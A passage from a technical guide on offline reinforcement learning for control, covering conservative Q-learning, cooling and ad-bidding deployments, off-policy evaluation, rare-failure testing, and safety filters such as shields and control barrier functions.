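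The squared error keeps the estimates for logged actions close to their recorded results, or "anchored", in the words of the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The estimate for the full tank has no such anchor. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's average estimated value does not exceed its true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, especially if that action is common in the logs.

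Pessimism can also rule out the best action. Rawat tried CQL on the bus engine from the section on simulators, using logs in which no high-mileage engine was replaced. Replacing such an engine is worth 4.31, but CQL estimated its value at −2.78 and kept the worn engine for ever, which is worth 2.0. The method without pessimism also kept the engine. Someone has to try an untried action to find out that it is good, because no algorithm can reliably learn this from logs.

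### The commercial cooling experiments

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, used reinforcement learning to control cooling at two real sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The engineers had no accurate simulator and less than a year of logs from the existing rule-based controller.

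The policy received 50 observations, chosen from 176 available measurements, and its actions had 12 dimensions, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers running. The controller could check 59 constraints on its actions before acting. Another 24 applied to later sensor readings, so it had to predict whether an action would breach them. The reward was minus the energy used.

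Every five minutes the controller went through four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints.
2. Ten networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes for each combination, and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading.
3. It discarded every combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. If a water temperature had to stay below 45°F, for example, a prediction of 44.2°F with a deviation of 1°F would fail.
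4. In 95% of cases it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. In the other 5%, about 14 decisions a day, it explored, favouring combinations with low predicted energy use and a large deviation.

If no combination remained, the old controller took over. Simple rules set the number of chillers, because a chiller could need up to two hours between switches and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far, including data from the previous day's policy.

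The learned policy and the old controller alternated days for three months at each site. The engineers excluded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still had an effect. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned policy used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and met the constraints about as often.

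Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water and cut their power use by more than the extra fan power. The policy also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. When a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, the policy set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F.

These field results are unusually good because the system was compared with a controller that the engineers had just retuned. But the tests ran in the months between warm and cool weather, and the saving was smaller on hot days with a heavy load, when the equipment has little spare capacity. The saving might therefore be smaller over a full year in a hot climate. It grew during the experiment, possibly because of more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The engineers had no time to test the system with parts removed, so nobody knows how much each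 part contributed.

### The model that ignored its own actions

Early versions of the model had low prediction error but were useless for choosing between actions, because they had learned to ignore the controller's settings. The old controller followed fixed rules and had left many settings the same throughout the logs, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's load alone.

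Subtracting the ensemble's deviation would not catch this fault. If none of the ten networks' predictions depend on the settings, the predictions will be similar, so the deviation will stay small where it should be large.

Luo and colleagues used sensitivity tests to expose the problem. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from the data and from engineers' knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton is a unit of cooling equal to roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The early models predicted no difference. The engineers wrote a few dozen such tests and combined the results into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

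Removing most of the inputs forced the networks to use the settings. The engineers accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the engineers dropped the old controller's data and trained only on data from the learned policy. They discarded about ten times as much data as they kept, but the settings varied far more in the remaining data.

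### Meta's bidding controller

Meta's advertising system bids in auctions for advertisers, using a formula with about two dozen constants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company improved the constants without replacing the formula.

The first step was to add variety to the logs. On a small share of traffic, the system multiplied each bid by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5%, so a $2 bid usually became one between $1.90 and $2.10. Noise of a fixed dollar size would have overwhelmed small bids and hardly changed large ones. The system also limited changes to 50%, but that is ten standard deviations, so the limit would almost never have applied. The noise reduced performance by about 0.5%, which was close to the most that Meta would accept for the two weeks of data collection.

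The resulting logs covered about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. The engineers trained the constants with CQL, using a neural network to estimate the value of each bid. They then deployed the old formula with the new constants, without the network. This keeps the controller fast and easy to explain, but limits the gain to what the formula can express.

Meta had a simulator, which it used to choose the training settings. With the weight on the CQL penalty, α, set to 0.1, the policy improved steadily, and the simulated gain stayed above 0.5% late in training. With smaller weights, performance changed abruptly during training, and with α = 1, the policy barely differed from the old one. Stability mattered because the engineers could run only a few live tests, so they had to pick a version without trying them all.

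The new constants then improved the main performance measure by 0.17% in a week-long live test, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 0.30%. After the launch, a second test with the old constants as the challenger showed a gain of 0.16% for the new ones. Each test covered about 50 billion ad impressions. The live gain was about a third of the simulated one, and an effect this small would be hard to detect in a system with less traffic than Meta's.

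### How much exploration to buy

The performance lost to exploration can be compared with the expected gain. Meta does not say what share of its traffic had noise added, but if it was 5% for 14 days, the total loss would have been 0.5% × 0.05 × 14 = 0.35% of one day's performance. A gain of 0.17% a day on all traffic would make up for that in about two days, not counting the engineers' time.

Small random changes up and down mostly cancel out, and the remaining loss grows roughly with the square of the noise, so with noise of 10% Meta would have lost about 2% instead of 0.5%. But the information from each decision also grows with the square of the noise, so engineers could reach the same precision with a quarter of the data, and the total loss would be about the same. An operator who can wait should therefore prefer small changes over a long period, since they limit the damage on any one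 day.

This only works for fine adjustments. Varying the heat store's charge by a few percentage points around 70% shows little about how a full tank behaves. To learn that, the operator has to raise the charge in steps and check the results before each one.

Too much noise can also spoil the training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, alternated between collecting data and offline training in a simulation of Alibaba's advertising auctions. Some noise improved the next policy, but a lot made it worse, because pessimistic methods stay close to the policy that collected the data, and the noise had made that policy bad.

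Noise that changes with every bid can partly cancel itself out, because when it raises one bid, Alibaba's controller lowers the next to keep spending steady. Li and colleagues instead changed the policy's parameters at random only once a day. This gave the same average return but more exceptionally good days to learn from. The equivalent for the heat store would be to try a different charging plan for a whole day instead of changing the heater's power at random every three minutes.

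### How to bound it

The simplest bound limits the size of each change. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can only adjust two constants of an existing PID controller, which still sets the bids. Once a day, for each campaign, the system lowers each constant by a fixed percentage, leaves it alone or raises it, which gives nine combinations.

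Pinterest also limits how much of the business its experiments can affect by reserving part of each campaign's traffic and budget for exploration, with separate groups of users, so a bad choice can't spend the rest of the budget. Within that part, it picks one of the nine combinations at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on the campaign's situation, Pinterest can use the logs to separate the effect of the constants from that of the situation, which wasn't possible with the old cooling controller's logs.

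In a seven-day test, the system reduced the cost per click by a statistically significant 0.25%, with revenue about unchanged. In the two months after the rollout, the cost was 0.7% to 1% lower than in a small control group, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. The system uses a discount factor of zero, which makes it a contextual bandit, so its success is better evidence for this way of collecting data than for learning over long sequences.

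A third option is to bound the total loss. Li and colleagues require that

expected return while exploring ≥ (1 − ε) × return of a known safe policy.

If the safe policy earns 100 a day and ε is 5%, the expected return during exploration must stay at or above 95. Their method tracks the day's return so far and the return still expected, and allows riskier actions when the total leaves room above that minimum. But the bound applies to the average, so a single day can be much worse. To prevent irreversible damage, such as a burst tank, the operator needs hard limits on the actions themselves.

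### When to retrain

The cooling system needed daily retraining because it collected only about 300 examples a day and the facility managers expected it to match the old controller within weeks. It also needed retraining because the plant kept changing. Dirt gradually made the heat exchangers less efficient until someone cleaned them, and recalibrating a sensor shifted its readings overnight. Data from before such a change can mislead the model.

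Meta could collect its data in one two-week campaign and train once, because it had over a billion decisions and changed only a few constants. Pinterest retrains periodically on a recent window of data. A reasonable rule is to retrain when enough new exploratory data have arrived to change the estimates, and after any known change to the plant.

Each retrained model is a new policy, and a daily schedule leaves little time to check it. The cooling team's automatic sensitivity tests are a good example to follow, because if a new policy fails them, the previous day's version can keep running.

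### Offline training followed by cautious online learning

Many projects now train a policy on logs, then let it improve in live operation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training both an imitation baseline and an offline policy before any live tuning. It warns that online safety requirements apply as soon as the policy collects its own data, however good the offline training was.

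*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment. Fine-tuning them may take a lot of live data and can make them worse. The outcome varies with the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

Engineers therefore often train several candidate policies, but have limited time to test them live. With three candidates for the heat store and 30 nights for testing, comparing them for all 30 nights would leave no time to improve the best one, while tuning one from the start risks picking the wrong one. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes forecasting each candidate's progress from its recent live results and giving more time to the promising ones. This used limited live time better than committing to one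 policy or dividing the time equally.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that tuning should preserve whichever is better, the behaviour in the logs or the policy trained on them, while leaving enough room to learn. If the heat store's new policy already beats the timer, the engineers should keep the tuned version close to it. If it does worse than the timer, they should keep training on the timer's logs alongside the new data. The results strongly matched the paper's predictions in 45 of 63 cases and went the opposite way in three. The rule is therefore a good default, but the operator should still keep a copy of the policy from before tuning, in case training on live data makes performance worse.

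## Estimating performance and risk before release

A team with several candidate policies and little time to test on the live system has to decide which ones to try and whether any are too dangerous. *Off-policy evaluation* can help the team choose which to try by estimating a new policy's return from data recorded under another policy, such as the old controller's logs. Assessing danger requires different tests, because the harm is usually too rare to appear in those logs.

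### Reweighting old records

Importance weighting gives a record more weight if the new policy is more likely than the logging policy to make the choices in it. Suppose the old controller filled the heat store to 40% on 80 of 100 nights, saving €1.00 each time, and to 70% on the other 20, saving €1.60. The new policy would choose 70% with probability 0.6. Each 70% night gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each 40% night a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the estimated saving per night is

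(80 × 0.5 × €1.00 + 20 × 3 × €1.60) / 100 = €1.36.

When a record contains several decisions, the ratios multiply:

weight = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

estimated return = average of (weight × return).

Here π is the new policy and μ is the logging policy. The method needs no model of the plant. Its estimates are right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and the logs cover everything the new policy does. A common refinement weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, because later decisions can't affect that reward.

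Multiplying the weights across steps makes the estimate unreliable in long tasks. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice, and the logging policy made that choice with probability one half at each of ten steps. On average, only one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. Matching records get a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero. A log of 500 records has a 61% chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate zero. If it contains exactly one match, the estimate is that record's return times 1,024/500, or about twice the return.

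Rawat shows the same effect with the bus engine from the section on simulators, using twelve records of four periods each. Only one record matched the new policy throughout. It had a return of 2.22 and a weight of 16, so the estimate was 16 × 2.22 / 12 ≈ 2.97, while the true value was 2.05. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records makes the estimate steadier, but here it just gives that one record's return. In a test with ten periods, 21 of 40 logs contained no matching record.

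The estimate depends on how much the two policies differ as well as on the number of steps. Choosing an action 90% of the time instead of 10% over ten steps can produce a weight as high as 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Choosing it 12.46% of the time instead of 10% over 100 steps gives about the same maximum weight. In a small test problem, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a large difference over a few steps made estimates less accurate than a small difference over many steps. Old logs are therefore better suited to judging modest changes to the old controller.

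### Fitting a value model and correcting it

The second method fits a value model to the logs and asks it what the new policy would earn. It resembles Q-learning, but the target uses the new policy's next action instead of the best one:

Q(s, a) ≈ average of [r + γ Q(s′, action that π takes in s′)].

The estimated return is then the average Q over the recorded starting states, with π choosing the first action. This method doesn't multiply weights, so the estimate is much steadier. But if the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and more records of the same kind may not correct it.

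The *doubly robust* method starts with the model's estimate and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, each record contributes

model's value for π in s + weight × [r − Q(s, a)].

Suppose the model correctly predicts a saving of €1.00 at 40% but wrongly predicts €2.00 at 70%. The model alone gives an estimate of 0.4 × €1.00 + 0.6 × €2.00 = €1.60. On the 20 nights at 70%, the actual saving was €0.40 below the prediction, and each of those nights has a weight of 3. The correction is −€0.40 × 3 × 20/100 = −€0.24, which brings the estimate back to €1.36.

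Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this method to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

Dₜ = V(sₜ) + wₜ × [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where wₜ is the ratio for that one step and V is the model's value for the new policy. If Q is zero everywhere, this reduces to importance weighting. A good model leaves only small errors for the weights to magnify. In Rawat's ten-period engine test, the typical error was 0.36, compared with 4.96 for importance weighting.

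The doubly robust estimate is so called because it is right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are right, but it can still be imprecise. When Rawat kept the model correct but used wrong probabilities in a simulated programme of home visits, the bias was too small to detect, but the typical error grew from 0.76 to 6.42. The method also still multiplies weights along the whole record. With 500 records of 64 steps, the typical error was 124% of the true value, compared with 3% for a fitted model of the correct form. Another method, which compares how often the two policies visit each state instead of multiplying weights, had an error of 13%, but it works only if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next.

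Jiang and Li point out that engineers need separate data for training a policy and evaluating it. A policy's score on the records it was trained on will be too high, for the same reason that a policy chosen for its simulated score performs worse in reality than in simulation.

Even a sound estimate may be too imprecise to settle a decision. Rawat describes a trial of a phone app that encouraged inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 if the person was available. Using data from 37 people, researchers estimated that sending suggestions only at home or at work would add about 55 steps in the half hour after each decision, compared with sending none. But the 95% interval for the difference, measured in log steps, ran from −0.016 to 0.402, so the policy may have no benefit.

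### What the logs have to cover

All three methods depend on coverage. In every state that the new policy reaches, the logging policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new policy would take:

if π(a | s) > 0, then μ(a | s) > 0.

The logs must also contain the states that the new policy would reach. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this coverage as the central challenge of learning from fixed data. A fitted model's predictions don't show when it is extrapolating to a missing state. Importance weighting doesn't reveal missing states directly either, but its average weight should be close to 1, and a much lower average suggests that some are missing. For example, if the new policy fills the tank completely on half the nights and the old one never did, the average weight will be about 0.5.

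The logs must also record anything that influenced both the old controller's choices and the results. If a caretaker filled the tank whenever tenants phoned to complain about the cold, and nobody logged the calls, full tanks will appear to cause cold flats.

### The promotions study

Rawat tested whether these methods could choose the best of six pricing policies in a simulated shop. The shop serves 40 customers in a row and offers each one a discount of 0 to 25%. Customers compare the offer with the average discount so far, so generous discounts make later customers harder to please. The best policy was to offer no discounts. Rawat used three logs, each with 500 runs of the shop. Discounts were random in the first log, mostly followed a rule that maximised immediate profit in the second, and came from a mix of seven past pricing policies in the third. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.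 A rank correlation of 1 means the method put the policies in the right order, and the loss is how much less the chosen policy earned than the best one.

| Method | Measure | Random discounts | One past policy | Seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | Rank correlation | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Fitted model | Loss | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Rank correlation | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
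| Doubly robust | Loss | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Importance weighting | Rank correlation | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |
| Importance weighting | Loss | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

With random discounts, the fitted model was useless for choosing among the six policies. Picking one at random would have lost about 0.20 on average.

The random log included every discount many times, but it had little data on low values of the state that mattered, the average discount so far. Random discounts average about 12.5%. For the average to be zero after ten customers, all ten would have to get no discount by chance, which happens about once in 60 million runs. The no-discount policy keeps the average low. Even though Rawat mixed some random discounts into the policies being scored, this policy spent 75% of its time at averages below the lowest 1% in the random log. The model had to extrapolate there, and it undervalued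 this policy, which was the best one, by 0.23. The best and worst policies differed by only 0.34.

Each of the seven past policies kept its discounts high or low for a whole run, so together they covered the full range of averages. Their records also gave a larger *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted records that the weighted ones are worth, calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For the best policy, it was about 69, compared with 1.5 in the random log.

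The study is a small simulation, and its third log was unusually favourable because four of the six candidate policies had helped produce it. A new policy unlike any past one might be harder to score. Still, the explanation is convincing and applies to slow-moving systems generally. It is another reason to vary the heat store's charging plan a day at a time, because random switching every few minutes keeps the tank about half full.

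Logs also can't show how people would react to a policy they haven't encountered. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) replayed advertising auctions with different minimum prices but kept the recorded bids fixed, whereas real buyers might change their bids or leave. The study also tested its preferred policy on a later season, again with fixed bids, so a stable ranking didn't show that the policy was ready to launch.

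### How many trials a rare failure needs

A policy can have an excellent average return and still cause a disaster once in 10,000 nights. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 nights without a burst pipe, the operator can rule out only burst rates above about 1% per night, at 95% confidence. For very few trials, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses it for small medical trials. With ten trials and no failures, the bound is 26%.

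To show that failures happen less than once in a million nights, the operator needs about three million nights without one. That would take one building 8,200 years and 500 buildings more than 16 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million nights. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

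The trials must also be independent and resemble real operation. Five hundred buildings in the same cold spell share much of their risk, so they count as fewer than 500 independent trials. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts after every retraining. A simulator can run three million nights quickly, but the resulting bound applies to the failure rate in the simulator, and the test can't reveal burst pipes if the simulator doesn't model them.

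### Searching for failures

Random testing mostly covers easy cases. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures recorded earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

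One test used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 runs to find a fall, while the guided search needed 33. Random testing took 77 hours and the guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Even 300,000 random runs, more than the agent had in training, would have found no fall about 6% of the time.

The search can also estimate how often failures happen, using the same weighting as before:

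failure rate = average of [(normal probability of the condition / its probability in the test) × failure],

where "failure" is 1 or 0. Suppose nights with both hard frost and a faulty sensor make up 1% of normal operation but half of 1,000 tests. Each of those tests has a weight of 0.02. If 100 of them end in failure and no other test does, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

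The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may steer the search away from it, and the estimated failure rate may be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures.

Another method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely path to failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how the method uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to choose disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. This agent earns reward for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. Earlier researchers used the method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system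 to find the most likely paths to a mid-air collision. Which paths count as most likely depends on the probabilities that engineers assign to the disturbances.

The choice of test conditions and pass criteria can greatly change the result. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a controller that spins a reversing car through 180° and drives on. Language-model agents tuned the controller by trial and error rather than by standard reinforcement learning, but it poses the same testing problem. Its reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from one starting condition, but only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials under other conditions passed.

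That drop overstates how fragile the controller is, because the trials also varied two of its own settings. Half of the twelve combinations never worked, and the best passed in 56.2% of trials, still far below 90%. The pass mark also mattered, because under a looser score that included turning after the manoeuvre had ended, the top-rated combination never completed the turn while the controller was active.

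Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that starts with extreme conditions and fills in the boundary between passing and failing. It used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 passes. It missed the other 14, which were in two small regions surrounded by failures. A search like this could also miss a small region of failures surrounded by passes.

### Tests with real hardware

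In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computer, and sometimes real valves or motors, to a simulation of the rest of the plant. For the heat store, the real controller would receive simulated temperatures and send its commands through the real network. This can expose integration faults, such as late commands, rounding errors and lost messages, that a purely software test would miss. Engineers can also connect a real component when they would otherwise have to guess its inner workings. But the simulated part can still be wrong, and the test has to run at the speed of the real hardware. A simulated week takes a week, so the method is poorly suited to counting rare failures.

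Running the complete machine also tests the simulator. Chandra Shekar and colleagues had a real car perform the manoeuvre twice in an empty car park. It turned by 179.3° and 170.7°, close to the simulated average of 181.6°. But the simulated sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, and the simulated car body leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. The simulator was therefore usable for predicting whether the car would complete the turn, but not whether it would roll over. Two successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, and both runs were at low speed in conditions the simulator had predicted to be safe.

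### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs without sampling them. Suppose a tiny network sets the heater's power in kilowatts from the water temperature T:

power = 2 × max(0, 85 − T).

For every T from 85 to 95°C, 85 − T is at most zero, so the power is zero. This proves that the heater stays off throughout this range, including at temperatures nobody tested.

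Larger networks are harder because each hidden unit of this kind can be either on or off. Tracking only each unit's lowest and highest values is fast but can be too cautious. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0 and 5, their difference is always zero, but the separate ranges allow anything from −5 to 5. Exact methods split the problem into on and off cases, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

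Reluplex, a verification program that Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, checked 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden units. It proved some of the required properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few checks. Later programs can handle larger networks, but verification still gets harder quickly as networks grow.

A proof also covers only the stated property. Showing that the heater stays off above 85°C doesn't show that the tank stays below 90°C, since the thermometer may be wrong or heat may come from elsewhere. Proving a limit on the tank's temperature requires a model of the plant, and if that model is wrong, the real tank may exceed the limit.

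### What a reviewer should ask for

- Estimates of the policy's return from at least two methods, with confidence intervals, on data that played no part in training. The baseline controller and a policy that simply imitates the logs should have scores from the same data. If the new policy does worse than imitation, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking for overfitted values and poor data.
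- A description of the logs, including their age, the logging policy, the probability of each action, and any later changes to the plant or its users.
- A comparison of the states that the new policy reaches with those in the logs, along with the effective sample size. If the policy relies on a learned model, the reviewer should also see sensitivity tests like those in the cooling experiments.
- Results on the intended objective, measured separately from the reward.
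- The number of independent trials behind each safety claim, the number of failures, and the upper bound that follows.
- The conditions that the failure search could vary, the failures it found, and whether the engineers repeated it on the final version of the policy.
- Tests under conditions that training kept fixed, with pass marks that were not part of the reward.
- Results from real hardware, including which simulated measurements matched and which did not.
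- For each formal proof, the exact statement, the range of inputs and the assumptions about the plant.
- A list of questions that only a live trial can answer, such as how tenants or bidders will react.

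## Limiting what the policy can do in operation

Testing before release can't show that a policy will never break a limit, because ruling out the rarest failures would take millions of trials. Engineers therefore also restrict what the policy can do while it is running. Penalizing violations in the reward doesn't guarantee that any single decision will stay within the limit, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out.

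The methods in the table run roughly from limits on single commands to guarantees about the plant's whole future.

| Method | Guarantee | Needs to know | Acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Every command is a permitted one | Which commands each situation rules out | Before the policy chooses | Crude rules also block good actions |
| Constrained training | Average breaches stay within a budget, if training succeeds | A measurable cost for each breach | Only in training | Unstable training, with breaches along the way |
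| Shield | A logical rule always holds in a simplified model | A finite model of the plant | At each decision | The model grows very fast with the number of variables |
| Control barrier function | The plant stays within the limit if the model's error is bounded | A one-step model and a valid measure of the margin | After the policy chooses | Caution near the limit |
| Predictive safety filter | A safe plan exists at every step, under the same condition | A model for many steps and a safe region to end in | After the policy chooses | An optimisation at every step |
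| Fallback controller | Trusted control returns in time | The states from which the trusted controller can recover | When the policy leaves its range | Lost savings and repeated switching |

### Masks and clamps

An action mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others. For example, if a policy would switch a heat and power unit off with probability 0.5, run it low with 0.3 and run it high with 0.2, a mask that forbids switching off changes the last two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Lademann and colleagues used a mask to enforce the three-hour minimum run in Darmstadt. While the mask keeps one unit on, 54 of the 81 combinations of settings remain available.

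For continuous actions, the equivalent is a clamp. In the occupied house described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a fixed rule blocked thermostat setpoints below 17°C for both controllers. Masks and clamps need almost no computation and can't fail because of bad predictions, but they only limit the command. A house with a setpoint of 17°C can still cool to 12°C if the boiler breaks down.

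### Constraints that hold on average

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost to the decision process from the first section. For the heat store, the cost could be 1 for every minute above 85°C. Training then looks for the highest expected return among policies whose expected total cost is at most a budget d. The usual method maximises

return − λ × (cost − d),

where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. During training, λ rises while the cost is over budget and falls, but never below zero, while it is under. The designers choose a budget, and the training finds the penalty that enforces it.

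This can go wrong because the policy and the penalty keep changing in response to each other. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem as unstable, and in its simulations a method of this kind gave very different results from one training run to the next. The policy may also have to break the constraint repeatedly before it learns to satisfy it.

Even successful training controls only an average. If the budget is one minute per night, a policy that overheats the tank for 100 minutes on one night in 100 meets it exactly. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore consider such constraints unsuitable where a single failure would be catastrophic. A stricter version limits the average over the worst 5% of nights, which is 20 minutes in this example. That would expose the bad night, but it is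 still an average. Constrained training is a reasonable choice for wear or discomfort, where the total matters more than any single event.

### Shields built from a logical rule

A shield enforces a rule such as "the tank never goes above its top level". Engineers first simplify the plant to a finite number of states. Suppose the tank has ten levels, and the heater, once started, must run for three steps and adds one level per step. Starting it at level 8 breaks no rule immediately, but if nobody uses hot water, the tank will go above level 10 on the third step.

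A program finds such traps by working backwards from the forbidden states. It marks every state from which a breach may become unavoidable, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. In this example, the shield lets the heater start at level 7 but not at level 8. A mask that only forbade heating a full tank would act too late.

Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which use a simplified model with discrete levels, from filters that work directly on continuous quantities such as temperature. The simplification makes the logic checkable, but ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. The proof covers only the simplified plant, so if the real heater sometimes adds one and a half levels per step, the tank can still overflow.

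### A barrier at 85 degrees

A *control barrier function* measures the margin to a limit. The margin h is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At each step, the filter requires

next margin ≥ ρ × current margin,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If a model predicts that the proposed action satisfies this rule, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that does.

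Suppose the limit is 85°C, the tank is at 81°C, and the margin may shrink by at most a quarter per step, so ρ is 0.75. The margin is now 4 degrees and must be at least 3 at the next step, so the temperature may rise to at most 82°C. If it rises as far as allowed each time, the next two maximums are 82.75°C and about 83.3°C, and the temperature approaches 85°C but never passes it.

Now suppose the filter's model underpredicts heating by 1.5 degrees at every step, and the policy always heats as much as the filter permits. The real margin then follows

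next margin = 0.75 × current margin − 1.5.

The temperature goes from 81°C to 83.5°C, then to about 85.4°C, which is already a breach, and then to 86.8°C. It settles where the margin stops changing:

h = 0.75h − 1.5, so h = −6,

which is 91°C. An error of 1.5 degrees per step has become a breach of 6 degrees. In general, the breach approaches the error divided by 1 − ρ. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a bound of the same form for errors that arise when a simulator advances in discrete time steps.

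If the engineers know the size of the error, they can add it to the required margin:

predicted next margin ≥ 0.75 × current margin + 1.5.

At 81°C, the filter now accepts only a predicted temperature of 80.5°C or less. The real temperature is then at most 82°C, as originally intended, and the same guarantee holds at every later step, so the tank stays below 85°C. But when the model is right, the stricter limit wastes storage capacity, because the margin settles at h = 0.75h + 1.5, or 6 degrees, and the tank never stays hotter than 79°C.

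Finding the right error bound is harder on real equipment. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured a maximum model error of 0.1267 on a small drone. Because the data had many outliers, they set the filter's bound to the mean plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. This made the filter less restrictive, but its guarantee no longer covered the largest error they had measured. Adding one standard deviation to the commercial cooling controller's predictions was a similar compromise.

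The rule must also suit what the equipment can do. Zhang and colleagues tested a barrier on a simulated object with limited braking power, using a model that ignored the limit. Of the runs that could have stayed safe, 99.95% did so under a cautious rule, but none did under a rule that permitted a much faster approach, because the filter commanded more braking than the object could deliver.

### Planning a way out

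A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead. Like model predictive control, it plans a series of actions and carries out only the first, but its aim is to stay as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The plan has to meet two conditions:

- Every predicted state stays within the limits, for any model error up to the assumed bound.
- The last state lies in a region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

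The second condition makes the guarantee last. At the next step, the system can still follow the rest of the old plan and then switch to the simple controller, so it always has at least one safe option.

The drone's filter planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second. Adding it to training, with two related changes, raised the time per step from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds. With a slower, more realistic simulator, the time rose only from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. For a heat store that needs a decision every three minutes, even a slow optimisation would be fast enough, so the main difficulty is getting a good model.

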